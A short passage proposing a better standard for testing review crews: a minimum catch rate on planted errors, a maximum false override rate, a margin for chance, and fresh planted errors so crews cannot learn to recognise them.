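A better standard would set a minimum catch rate on planted errors and a maximum false override rate on planted correct decisions. It would need a margin for chance, since a crew that catches 31 of 39 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 64% to 90%. It would also need fresh errors, or crews would learn to recognize the planted ones. A shift in the override rate could still prompt the unit to plant errors and find out what has changed.
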